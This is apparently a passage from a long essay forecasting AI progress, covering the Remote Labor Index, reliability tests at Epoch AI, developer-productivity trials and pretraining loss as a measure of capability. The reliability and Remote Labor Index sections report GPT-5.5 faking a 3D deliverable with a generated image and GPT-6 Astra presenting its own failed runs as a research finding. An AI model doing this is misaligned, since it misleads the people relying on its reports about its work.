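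Automatic marking can itself inflate scores. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index with an AI judge. The researchers adjusted the judge until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, as the human evaluators had. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it should have modelled in 3D. A judge had to open the 3D file and look at the crude model inside to notice this. The AI judge did rank the models almost correctly, so automatic marking can show which model is better even when it greatly overstates how good both are.

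### The Remote Labor Index

Erdil wrote in April 2025 that no benchmark captured the ability to automate remote work. Six months later, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark meant to measure this ability. They collected 240 projects, mostly by paying experienced freelancers for copies of past work. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed and the finished result. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took over 100 hours.

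An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three people compare its result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects for which the majority say yes. In October 2025 Manus had the highest rate, 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' results, corrupted files in 18% and missing parts in 36%, including a video that ran for eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client had asked for.

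Scores then rose quickly. The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Success rate per part, if a project has ten parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 69% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 73% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 83% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 92% |

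(Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gave 16.1% for Fable 5 in July.)

The last column illustrates how whole-project scores can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply. It assumes that every project has ten parts, that the AI is equally likely to get each part right, and that one failure ruins the project. The success rate per part then rises fairly steadily from 69% to 92%, while the automation rate rises more than sixteenfold. A sceptic who saw 2.5% in 2025 could easily have thought AI was much further from doing such work than it was.

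Some of the improvement came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, provided more than 30 professional applications, and added a second AI that criticised the work and sent it back for correction. But large differences between models remained. Under the July conditions Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8, although it also had three times the budget. In November Anthropic reported about 21% for its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, half of Fable 5.2's score. Users may hardly notice this difference. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) found Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

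The human evaluators could also be too generous. They spent an average of 11 minutes on each result, so they may miss faults that a client might find after using a design for a month. Mazeika and colleagues also expected evaluators to agree less often as the AI's work became more complex.

Even so, the claim that AI is far from being able to complete commissioned freelance work is out of date. If the automation rate follows an S-curve, with its log-odds rising at the average pace since October 2025, it will reach 90% in the second half of 2027. That would not amount to automating remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The excluded work requires many of the abilities that the sceptics consider most important.

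The index does give one reason to doubt extrapolations of time horizons, which assume that tasks become harder for AI as they take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less successful on projects that had taken freelancers longer, and if anything was slightly more successful. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music that a professional could write down quickly. A long time horizon in software is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do in other fields.

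### Reliability and accountability

An employer usually needs to know that work is right without redoing it. If an AI gets nine out of ten reports right and nobody knows which one is wrong, a person still has to check all ten. Narayanan and Kapoor described a system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Someone also has to answer for mistakes. The researcher who debated Finnveden expected this to raise the standard for machines, because the company that made or ran a system would be blamed for all its errors.

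Finnveden thought that an error rate of 0.1–1% would be acceptable for many tasks. At that rate, a person who ordered something cheap every day would get the wrong item roughly once a year. People already put up with higher error rates from spell checkers and translation programs. The required reliability therefore differs greatly between jobs, and a forecaster can't represent it with a single threshold.

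Epoch AI tested this on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models some of the organisation's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the criteria used for employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. All of those results would have needed revision if an employee had submitted them.

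One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why meeting 65% of the criteria may be worth much less than 65% of an employee's work. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader would have had to examine the experiment to avoid drawing a false conclusion.

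*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested another six models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index hardly reflected this difference in real work, which is good evidence for the sceptics. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, so it is harder to solve the reliability problem by having them check themselves.

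But the finding that AI passes none of the tasks understates its progress. Epoch AI had already removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and that step is now partly automated. If researchers drop every task that AI learns to do, only tasks that it fails will remain. Two Claude models also analysed a data centre to the standard expected of a contractor. And if the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's best model closed about half the gap to 100% within a few weeks.

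### Programmers who know their code

In most benchmarks, everyone starts without background knowledge, whereas an experienced employee knows a project's history and what colleagues will accept. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

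Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

The sceptics attribute the slowdown to AI's lack of the programmers' knowledge of the project, which meant the programmers spent time explaining, waiting and correcting. But the trial tested only the tools of early 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on code the programmers already knew extremely well, so it isn't evidence that AI slows down programmers in general.

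METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026, in *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design*. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though the uncertainty range for both estimates included no effect. METR thought both estimates of the time saved were probably too low, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Forecasters can therefore learn little from the 2025 slowdown about the tools of late 2026.

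The programmers thought AI had made them considerably faster, but the researchers found it had made them slower. This gap still matters because forecasts that rely on employees' own estimates of their speed-up, such as one of Lifland and colleagues' November methods, could have a similar error. The size of that error may have changed since 2025.

### Learning on the job

Patel argued that people are valuable at work mainly because they improve. They remember what went wrong, notice what their colleagues like and pick up many small habits that nobody writes down. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to help produce his podcast, and found that language models did reasonable work on the first day but did not improve the way a new employee would.

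Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student tries once and goes home at the first mistake. The teacher then writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Better instructions would help, but nobody would learn to play this way. A model can read notes from its earlier sessions, and developers can train it further on particular skills, but Patel doubted that either came close to how people learn from experience.

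None of the curves in the previous sections directly measures this ability. METR's tasks are self-contained, each project on the Remote Labor Index starts afresh, and pretraining loss reflects what a model learned before anyone used it. An AI could improve on all three without getting better at learning on the job. Sceptics also have no curve from which to derive a date. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, and that by 2032 it would learn as easily as a person in any white-collar job. Like Cotra's weights, these dates are personal judgements.

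Removing this obstacle could also have an unusually large effect. Patel pointed out that copies of one model could work in thousands of jobs and combine what they learned, which no human workforce can do. A forecaster who agrees with him about the obstacle should therefore expect slower progress until someone removes it and possibly much faster progress afterwards.

Another argument is that AI can do many jobs without learning like a person. Cotra dropped a similar requirement in her 2022 revision. A model that can already use the techniques of a thousand specialists has less to learn when it starts a job. This argument is weakest for jobs that depend on knowledge found only inside one company.

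### From ability to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished between inventing an AI method, building a product on it and getting people to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around them. On this view, a test score measures progress in AI methods, while people and institutions limit how fast work changes. The delay would be longest in work such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence.

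Erdil estimated when the economic change would come by extrapolating revenue. People whose jobs can be done from home earn about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, and he estimated that they earn $20 trillion worldwide. He took the worldwide figure as the revenue AI would bring in if it did all such work. Companies spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, and it would take 7.6 doublings to get from there to $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, that would take seven or eight years, but fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue, for example, doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 30% longer than the last, AI revenue would reach $20 trillion in about 21 years.

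This method has the advantage of measuring what customers will pay for, but it may give too late a date for the technology itself. AI might be able to do a job years before it earns close to the wages of the people who do it, because competition lowers its price or employers are slow to change. Erdil also forecasts automation separately from its effect on growth. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date for American economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060, at least ten years after his median for automating remote work.

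He also expected AI's cost advantage to shrink. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at research that involves many steps. The Remote Labor Index gives this some support. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. A client who paid that much for every attempt and could use 15.8% of the results would spend about $950 per usable project, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same price per attempt, the cost would fall to about $360. A rising success rate can therefore make AI cheaper than a freelancer within months, although these figures leave out the cost of paying someone to find the usable results.

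Slow adoption delays Cotra's milestone because that milestone is an economic effect. It matters much less for an Automated Coder, which only one AI company needs to adopt.

### Whether AI research is easier to automate than other work

Most of the shortest forecasts assume that AI will first automate AI research, which will then produce the abilities AI still lacks. Erdil disagreed, arguing that AI research should not be much easier to automate than other remote work, because it is just as messy and writing code is only part of the job. He also expected research to run short of real-world data and of computing power for experiments. He gave about a 10% chance that within a decade algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without a large increase in computing power.

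Evidence from 2026 partly supports him. On Epoch AI's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They were much better at clearly defined coding and data analysis. In November, METR likewise found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

But a company can work faster without an AI that does a researcher's whole job. A person might spend a few minutes spotting GPT-6 Astra's faulty token limit and still save days of programming by using the model. Finnveden made a related point about chess in 2020. Computers beat the best players in the 1990s, but people working with computers could still beat computers alone long afterwards. Anyone who waited until people had nothing left to contribute before saying that computers had surpassed them would have been at least twenty years late.

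The sceptics' best reply is that the work AI cannot do limits how much it can speed up the whole job. If AI did 90% of a programmer's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the programmer would be ten times as fast. Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder is a twentyfold speed-up, which would require AI to do 95% of the work. The lack of one ability needed for only a tenth of the working day could therefore delay that milestone for years, unless the company found a way to manage without it.

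## Whether a lower training loss still means a more capable model

Sceptics accept that test scores are rising but doubt that the scores measure the ability to do whole jobs. Forecasts based on training loss also assume that lower loss leads to higher scores. Du and colleagues found that this relationship holds well for models trained on the same data in the same way. It is harder to establish for commercial models because their developers change the data and post-training between releases, and until late 2026 outsiders could only guess at their losses. OpenAI published its figures in November and Anthropic in December, as part of a discussion about using loss to set shared limits on AI development.

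### The case for loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He calls this predictor a compressor. The two are equivalent because better predictions let a computer store the same data in a smaller file. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to store, and one it gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit. On this view, loss measures the intelligence that comes from training the predictor, and test scores measure how well developers have harnessed it.

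Computer code shows why better prediction might require more ability. A program might contain a function and, further down, a test that gives the value the function should return. A model that has learned only the conventions of programming can predict the brackets and most of the variable names, but to predict the value, it has to work out what the function does. Once a model has learned the easy tokens, more of any further drop in loss has to come from harder tokens like that value.

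OpenAI measured loss on code from its own internal codebase, which it keeps out of the training data, so a model can't have memorised it. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training models, explains that public tests have become unreliable because their questions, or close variants of them, often appear in the training text.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the loss on this code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. That is a fall from about 1.43 to about 1.15 bits per token, so the newest models could compress the same code into about a fifth less space if they divide it into the same tokens. Each fall came with new abilities: first fluent conversation, later expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently solving open problems in mathematics.

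These are large gains in ability, but people matched them to loss values only afterwards. "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where," Yudkowsky wrote about the curve (post quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Someone who expects the loss to reach 0.7 in a particular year still doesn't know what a model with that loss could do. The new data don't provide a threshold linking loss to ability, which the Direct Approach tried to supply.

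### Large gains at nearly the same loss

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months from February to November than in the previous four years.

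The slow period is a bigger problem for Pachocki's argument. Mowshowitz observed that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 27 points between those two models, from 126 to 153, compared with 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Someone watching only the loss would have thought that OpenAI had almost stopped making progress.

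GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are another such pair. They have similar losses, but GPT-5.5, released fourteen months later, scores 159 on the index compared with 138 for GPT-4.5.

In Anthropic's reply, Jared Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had brought large gains in capability but "almost no change in loss" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, 2026). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists four of the OpenAI models he compared, with their scores on a version of the capabilities index.

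| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 answer directly. GPT-4o and o1 have equal losses, as one would expect if OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model or on two very similar ones. If so, nearly all of the 15.5 points between them must come from what happened after pretraining. Epoch AI found that the best models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year. At that rate, a 15.5-point gain would take about two and a half years, but OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o.

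GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking the two by loss puts them in the wrong order. Among models with similar post-training, though, a lower loss still seems to go with more ability. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which has a higher loss and, like GPT-4.5, does not reason at length. Some of those 10 points probably come from other improvements made in the nine months between the two releases, so this comparison does not show how much the lower loss contributed.

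Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. (Claude 3.6 is a common name for the second version of 3.5.) The larger increase came with 3.7, the first of Anthropic's models that could reason at length.

Several things changed at once when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI lists heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computation while a model answers, and the written reasoning itself, but it could not separate their effects. None of these changes affects the loss of the pretrained model, so a forecast based on that loss does not depend on which of them mattered most.

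Kaplan still called loss an excellent research tool and said it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. He also considered it a far better measure of capability than total training compute. A training method that gets more out of the same number of operations lowers the loss without changing the compute figure.

### What the published curves can't show

Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, but its values can't be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's. Each company measured loss on its own code, and the two codebases have different entropies because some code is more predictable. If a company subtracts one of its losses from another on the same text, the entropy cancels out, leaving only the improvement. According to oaoage, only the slopes of the two curves are therefore comparable. Even that comparison is rough, because the same improvement in a model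 may lower the loss more on one codebase than on another.

A model's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, also affects its loss per token. If a model's total surprise over a file is 250, its loss per token is 0.89 when the tokenizer splits the file into 280 tokens, but 1.00 when another tokenizer splits it into 250 longer ones, although the model has predicted the file equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the new one has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. Without a correction, the curve would understate the improvement from GPT-4 to its successors and look too flat from 2023 to 2025. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is unaffected because both came after the change.

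Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code, either. The Direct Approach's results depend heavily on that minimum, because in it the length of text a model can imitate is inversely proportional to the model's reducible loss. OpenAI's curve is consistent with a minimum of either 0.7 or 0.4 per token. If it were 0.7, the fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.80 would have cut the reducible loss from 0.29 to 0.10 and nearly tripled that length. If it were 0.4, the same fall would have increased the length by only about half.

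Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised the possibility that the sudden steepening in 2026 could be partly an artefact of the test. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects that some of the gains in pretraining may come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. A model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's codebase better without necessarily getting better at law or biology.

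Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on language models, also wanted to see the losses plotted against training compute. OpenAI gave only dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the loss fell because training runs grew or because methods improved. They also can't check whether OpenAI's models still follow a scaling law like the one fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues, which is the assumption that the Direct Approach extrapolates furthest.

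As Gundlach and colleagues argued, a better pretrained model can also have an important new ability even if its average loss is only slightly lower. In the example of the program with a test, suppose that one token in a thousand is a value the model has to work out, and that a better model raises the probability of the right value from 1% to 90%. The surprise at that token falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045, which is about a fifth of what OpenAI's loss fell in a typical year before 2026.

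Kaplan also objected that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. In an extreme case, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it, so its loss is infinite as soon as one appears in the test text, however capable the model is otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic have had little reason to inflate their loss figures so far. If companies adopted limits based on loss, they would have a reason to do so, and forecasters should then trust the published curves less. Kaplan's last objection was that such limits would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which would further weaken the link between loss and capability.

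### Open-weight models with the same perplexity

Comparisons between a few pairs of models show that capability can rise without a fall in loss, but not how much of the overall progress happens that way. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) estimates how much does. Ivanov used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because he could measure all their losses himself on the same text.

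Ivanov took the reasoning models that had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and an available base model, meaning the pretrained model before post-training. He had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on his machine. This left 19 models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's perplexity on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted the results for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted

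capability score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

where a, b and c are constants. The constant c is the one of interest. It gives the yearly gain of models whose base models predict text equally well, and it came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year in total. Dividing the first number by the second gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

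Perplexity and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the scores. The result changed little whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or the mixed text. This partly answers the criticism that OpenAI's curve depends on code, which recent models are trained on more. It leaves the question open for OpenAI's own models, because their mix of training data may have changed more than that of these 19 models.

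The 52% is a rough estimate of how much progress came without better prediction, because the 6.9 points describe all 19 models, including small ones, while the 13.3 points describe only the best model at each date. Newer models also tend to have lower perplexity, which makes the effects of date and perplexity hard to separate and partly explains the wide interval.

The 52% includes the effect of anything that improved over time without lowering perplexity. Better reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but developers might also have let their models reason for longer or chosen training data that helps with benchmarks. All three would raise the score, but choosing data for benchmarks would help less with paid work than the other two.

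Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump from non-reasoning to reasoning models, such as from GPT-4o to o1. For a period that includes that jump, such as 2024, the share of progress made without lower loss would be higher than 52%. OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 suggest a share close to 100%, if their published losses are comparable.

He was unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models. Their developers have more compute for reinforcement learning, which might raise the share. But OpenAI's loss has been falling much faster since February 2026, which might lower it.

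### Why human-level loss is not a threshold

Loss does not measure the intelligence of people and models on a single scale. In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that even small language models predict the next token of web text better than people do. Models therefore passed human-level loss years ago, when they could do hardly any of the work that people are paid for. This makes human-level loss a poor milestone for forecasts like Cotra's, which estimated when models would match the brain's computation.

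People do badly at predicting the next word partly because they never practise it. A model makes billions or trillions of such guesses in training, and learns how often each phrase follows another in recipes, legal notices and football reports. A doctor reading a colleague's notes needs to know what is wrong with the patient, which may affect only a few of the words, and doesn't need to predict whether the next word will be "patient" or "woman". On most of the text, the model predicts better than the doctor because of knowledge that has little to do with the doctor's job.

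A person's loss is also hard to measure. A model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and nobody can list tens of thousands of probabilities for each word of a text. Researchers can count how often someone's first guess is right, but to estimate perplexity they have to infer the probabilities from simpler questions.

The Direct Approach doesn't depend on any of this, because it uses people only as writers and judges. Its threshold depends on how far the model's probabilities are from those of human writing. People can write human text without being able to predict what other writers will say. A model could therefore have a much lower loss than any human reader and still write long texts that a judge would easily recognise as machine-written.

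Still, loss can be misleading when comparing different kinds of system. People are worse than GPT-4.5 at predicting text but better at most jobs. They learned much of what they can do by trial and error, and o1 and o3 acquired some of their abilities in a similar way. Loss is most useful for ranking models that differ only in how well they have learned to imitate text.

### Dates based on loss alone

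If about half of progress comes without a fall in loss, a forecast based only on falling loss will predict milestones too late. Suppose a milestone is 20 index points above the best open-weight model. At 13.3 points a year, open-weight models would reach it in 1.5 years. A forecaster who leaves out the 6.9 points a year that come at fixed perplexity would count only 6.4 points a year and predict 3.1 years. Using the ends of Ivanov's interval, the prediction would be 2.3 or 6 years.

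The size of the error depends on how the forecaster connected loss with ability. Finnveden drew his curves through eight GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained by the same methods, so the curves relate loss to ability under the methods of 2020. If post-training improves, models reach a given score at a higher loss, and therefore sooner, than the curves predict. A forecaster who instead plots successive releases, each with better post-training than the last, includes some of this improvement in the slope. That forecast would be late by a smaller margin, as long as post-training kept improving at the same pace relative to loss.

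The Direct Approach errs in the same direction. Its requirement is an upper bound, and the gap between GPT-4o and o1 is evidence that the bound is loose, although Epoch AI's index doesn't show by how many orders of magnitude. The gap also doesn't show that a small improvement on o3 would be transformative, because a high score on the index is a doubtful measure of the ability to do a whole job.

This reasoning would be weaker if gains at fixed loss turned out to be temporary. Epoch AI found both a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend that was two to three times as fast afterwards. Unlike a one-off jump, a faster trend keeps bringing forecast dates forward. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had sped up only once each, in 2024 for OpenAI and late 2025 for Anthropic, and suggested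 that large-scale reinforcement learning might explain both. If so, each company may get that speed-up only once, but the faster growth had continued at OpenAI for well over a year.

Post-training may also depend on what the model learned in pretraining. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge, post-training as letting it use that knowledge, and the surrounding software as letting it apply the knowledge to a task. If he is right, reinforcement learning on an unchanged base model should eventually stop producing gains. Ivanov's formula can't represent this dependence because it adds the effects of perplexity and time, which assumes that a year of better post-training helps a weak base model as much as a strong one. A developer could test for the dependence by applying the same reinforcement learning to several base models with different losses and comparing the gains.

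The index may also overstate how much capability improves at a fixed loss, because many of its tests are in programming and mathematics, where answers are easier to check. Pretraining might account for more of the improvement in work that is harder to check, which would make a date forecast from loss more accurate. Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 on such work would be useful, since GPT-4.5 has the lower loss but also the lower score on the index.

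The recent steep part of OpenAI's loss curve could lead a forecaster to a date that is too early. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 9 points. At that rate, the present decline of 0.156 a year would mean a gain of about 50 points a year. But the scores of OpenAI's main models rose from 153 in December 2025 to 161 in July 2026, which is about 13 points a year and no faster than before.

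That comparison ends too soon to be conclusive. GPT-5.5, released in April, still had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so most of the fall to below 0.8 came with later models. If their index scores rise much faster than 13 points a year, loss will have regained much of the importance Pachocki gives it. Otherwise, capability will have risen quickly while loss hardly moved, and then at its usual pace while loss fell quickly.

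Loss has also been difficult to forecast. OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902 in April 2025. At the rate of decline up to then, OpenAI would have reached 0.80 around the end of 2029, but it did so by November 2026. Even with a perfect formula for converting loss into ability, a forecaster who extrapolated that rate would have predicted any milestone at that level about three years too late.

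## Whether progress will continue, slow or speed up

A straight-line forecast assumes that AI will keep improving at its present rate. If such a forecast puts a milestone at the end of 2030, four years away, halving the rate now would delay it by four years, to the end of 2034. Doubling the rate would bring it forward by only two years, to the end of 2028. A slowdown therefore moves the date further than a speed-up by the same factor.

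### Chips, power and text

The supply of AI chips is already growing more slowly than it did in 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

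The leading AI companies have been expanding faster than the supply of AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The leading companies can keep this up for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Suppose they together use 40% of all AI compute, and their use grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold. Their share would be 64% after one year and more than 100% after two.

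The 40% is invented, but Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI, so frontier developers can still grow by taking a larger share. Once they can no longer do that, they can keep expanding at the same pace only if chip production accelerates. Companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI thinks such an acceleration would require dramatic economic changes. Supply also depends on more than processors. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

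Electric power limits how much compute a developer can put in one place. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the largest system of 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. No industrial site uses that much, so developers might have to spread a training run over several sites. Power has not slowed the growth of the largest sites so far. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly faster than the trend behind the projection. For a company whose final training runs stay below 10^26 FLOP, as most of Anthropic's did in 2026, the size of one site matters less than the total compute available for experiments and customers.

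Human-written text may run out sooner. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would have trained on all of it by some time between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, equal to about an eighth of that stock. But this limit is easier to get around than the one on chips, because developers can train on the same text several times, buy private text or have models generate more. Reinforcement learning also needs much less new text, though it does need problems and ways to check the answers.

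### Money

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To keep building data centres at that pace, the companies would have to borrow, draw on savings or sell shares.

AI-related shares fell sharply on 5 November that year, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending. Later that month the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system.

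Revenue has grown quickly enough to ease some of these worries. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. It grew at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. If revenue keeps growing faster than spending on compute, developers can pay for more of the chips themselves. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year and becoming a larger share of the total. That effect will end once Anthropic accounts for most of the revenue.

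Even if investment stopped growing abruptly, growth in installed compute would slow only gradually. If chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year for some time and then stay at their present level, installed compute still rises by about 90% in the first year, 50% in the second and 30% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. A forecaster who expects the AI boom to end in 2027 should therefore lower the growth rate over several years instead of assuming that progress stops.

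### Reinforcement learning from a low base

Some people expect progress to slow because developers may have used up an easy source of it. When they first trained models to reason at length, reinforcement learning took up a tiny part of the training compute, so they could multiply it many times while adding little to the total. For example, if pretraining a model takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 0.1, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold adds only 0.9 units.

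| Reinforcement learning | Total cost | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.1 | – |
| 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning add little to the total cost of training, the third is expensive, and the fourth requires a budget more than five times as large. Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would make training about a million times as expensive, which nobody could afford. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of the cost, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. If the budget grows fourfold a year, each tenfold increase takes 20 months.

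Ord's argument is convincing about compute but weaker about capability, because developers can also get more capability from the same compute by writing harder practice problems, improving the grading or starting from a better pretrained model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models also needed only modest training runs, so their gains did not depend on budgets too large to repeat.

### A slowdown forecast for 2026

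Early in 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* used this argument to make a dated forecast. It predicted that developers could keep scaling up reinforcement learning for "probably not much more than another year". In one of its scenarios, the doubling time of METR's time horizon, which had been about 3.5 months, returned to seven months by the end of 2026.

At the start of the year, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Doubling every 3.5 months would have brought it to 40 hours by mid-November, while the gradual slowdown in the scenario would have brought it to 20 to 25 hours. METR's November update put the newest models at about a working week, which matches the projection without a slowdown.

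The close match is partly luck, given how uncertain estimates of such long horizons are. The slowdown could also still come, a year later than in the scenario. But the case is a reason not to assume that progress will slow when one source of it runs out. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning kept test scores rising between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved. Anyone who had foreseen the flat loss in 2023 could reasonably have predicted a plateau. Someone who extends the overall trend is betting that developers will find a new source of progress each time one runs out, usually without knowing what it will be.

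### AI that helps to build better AI

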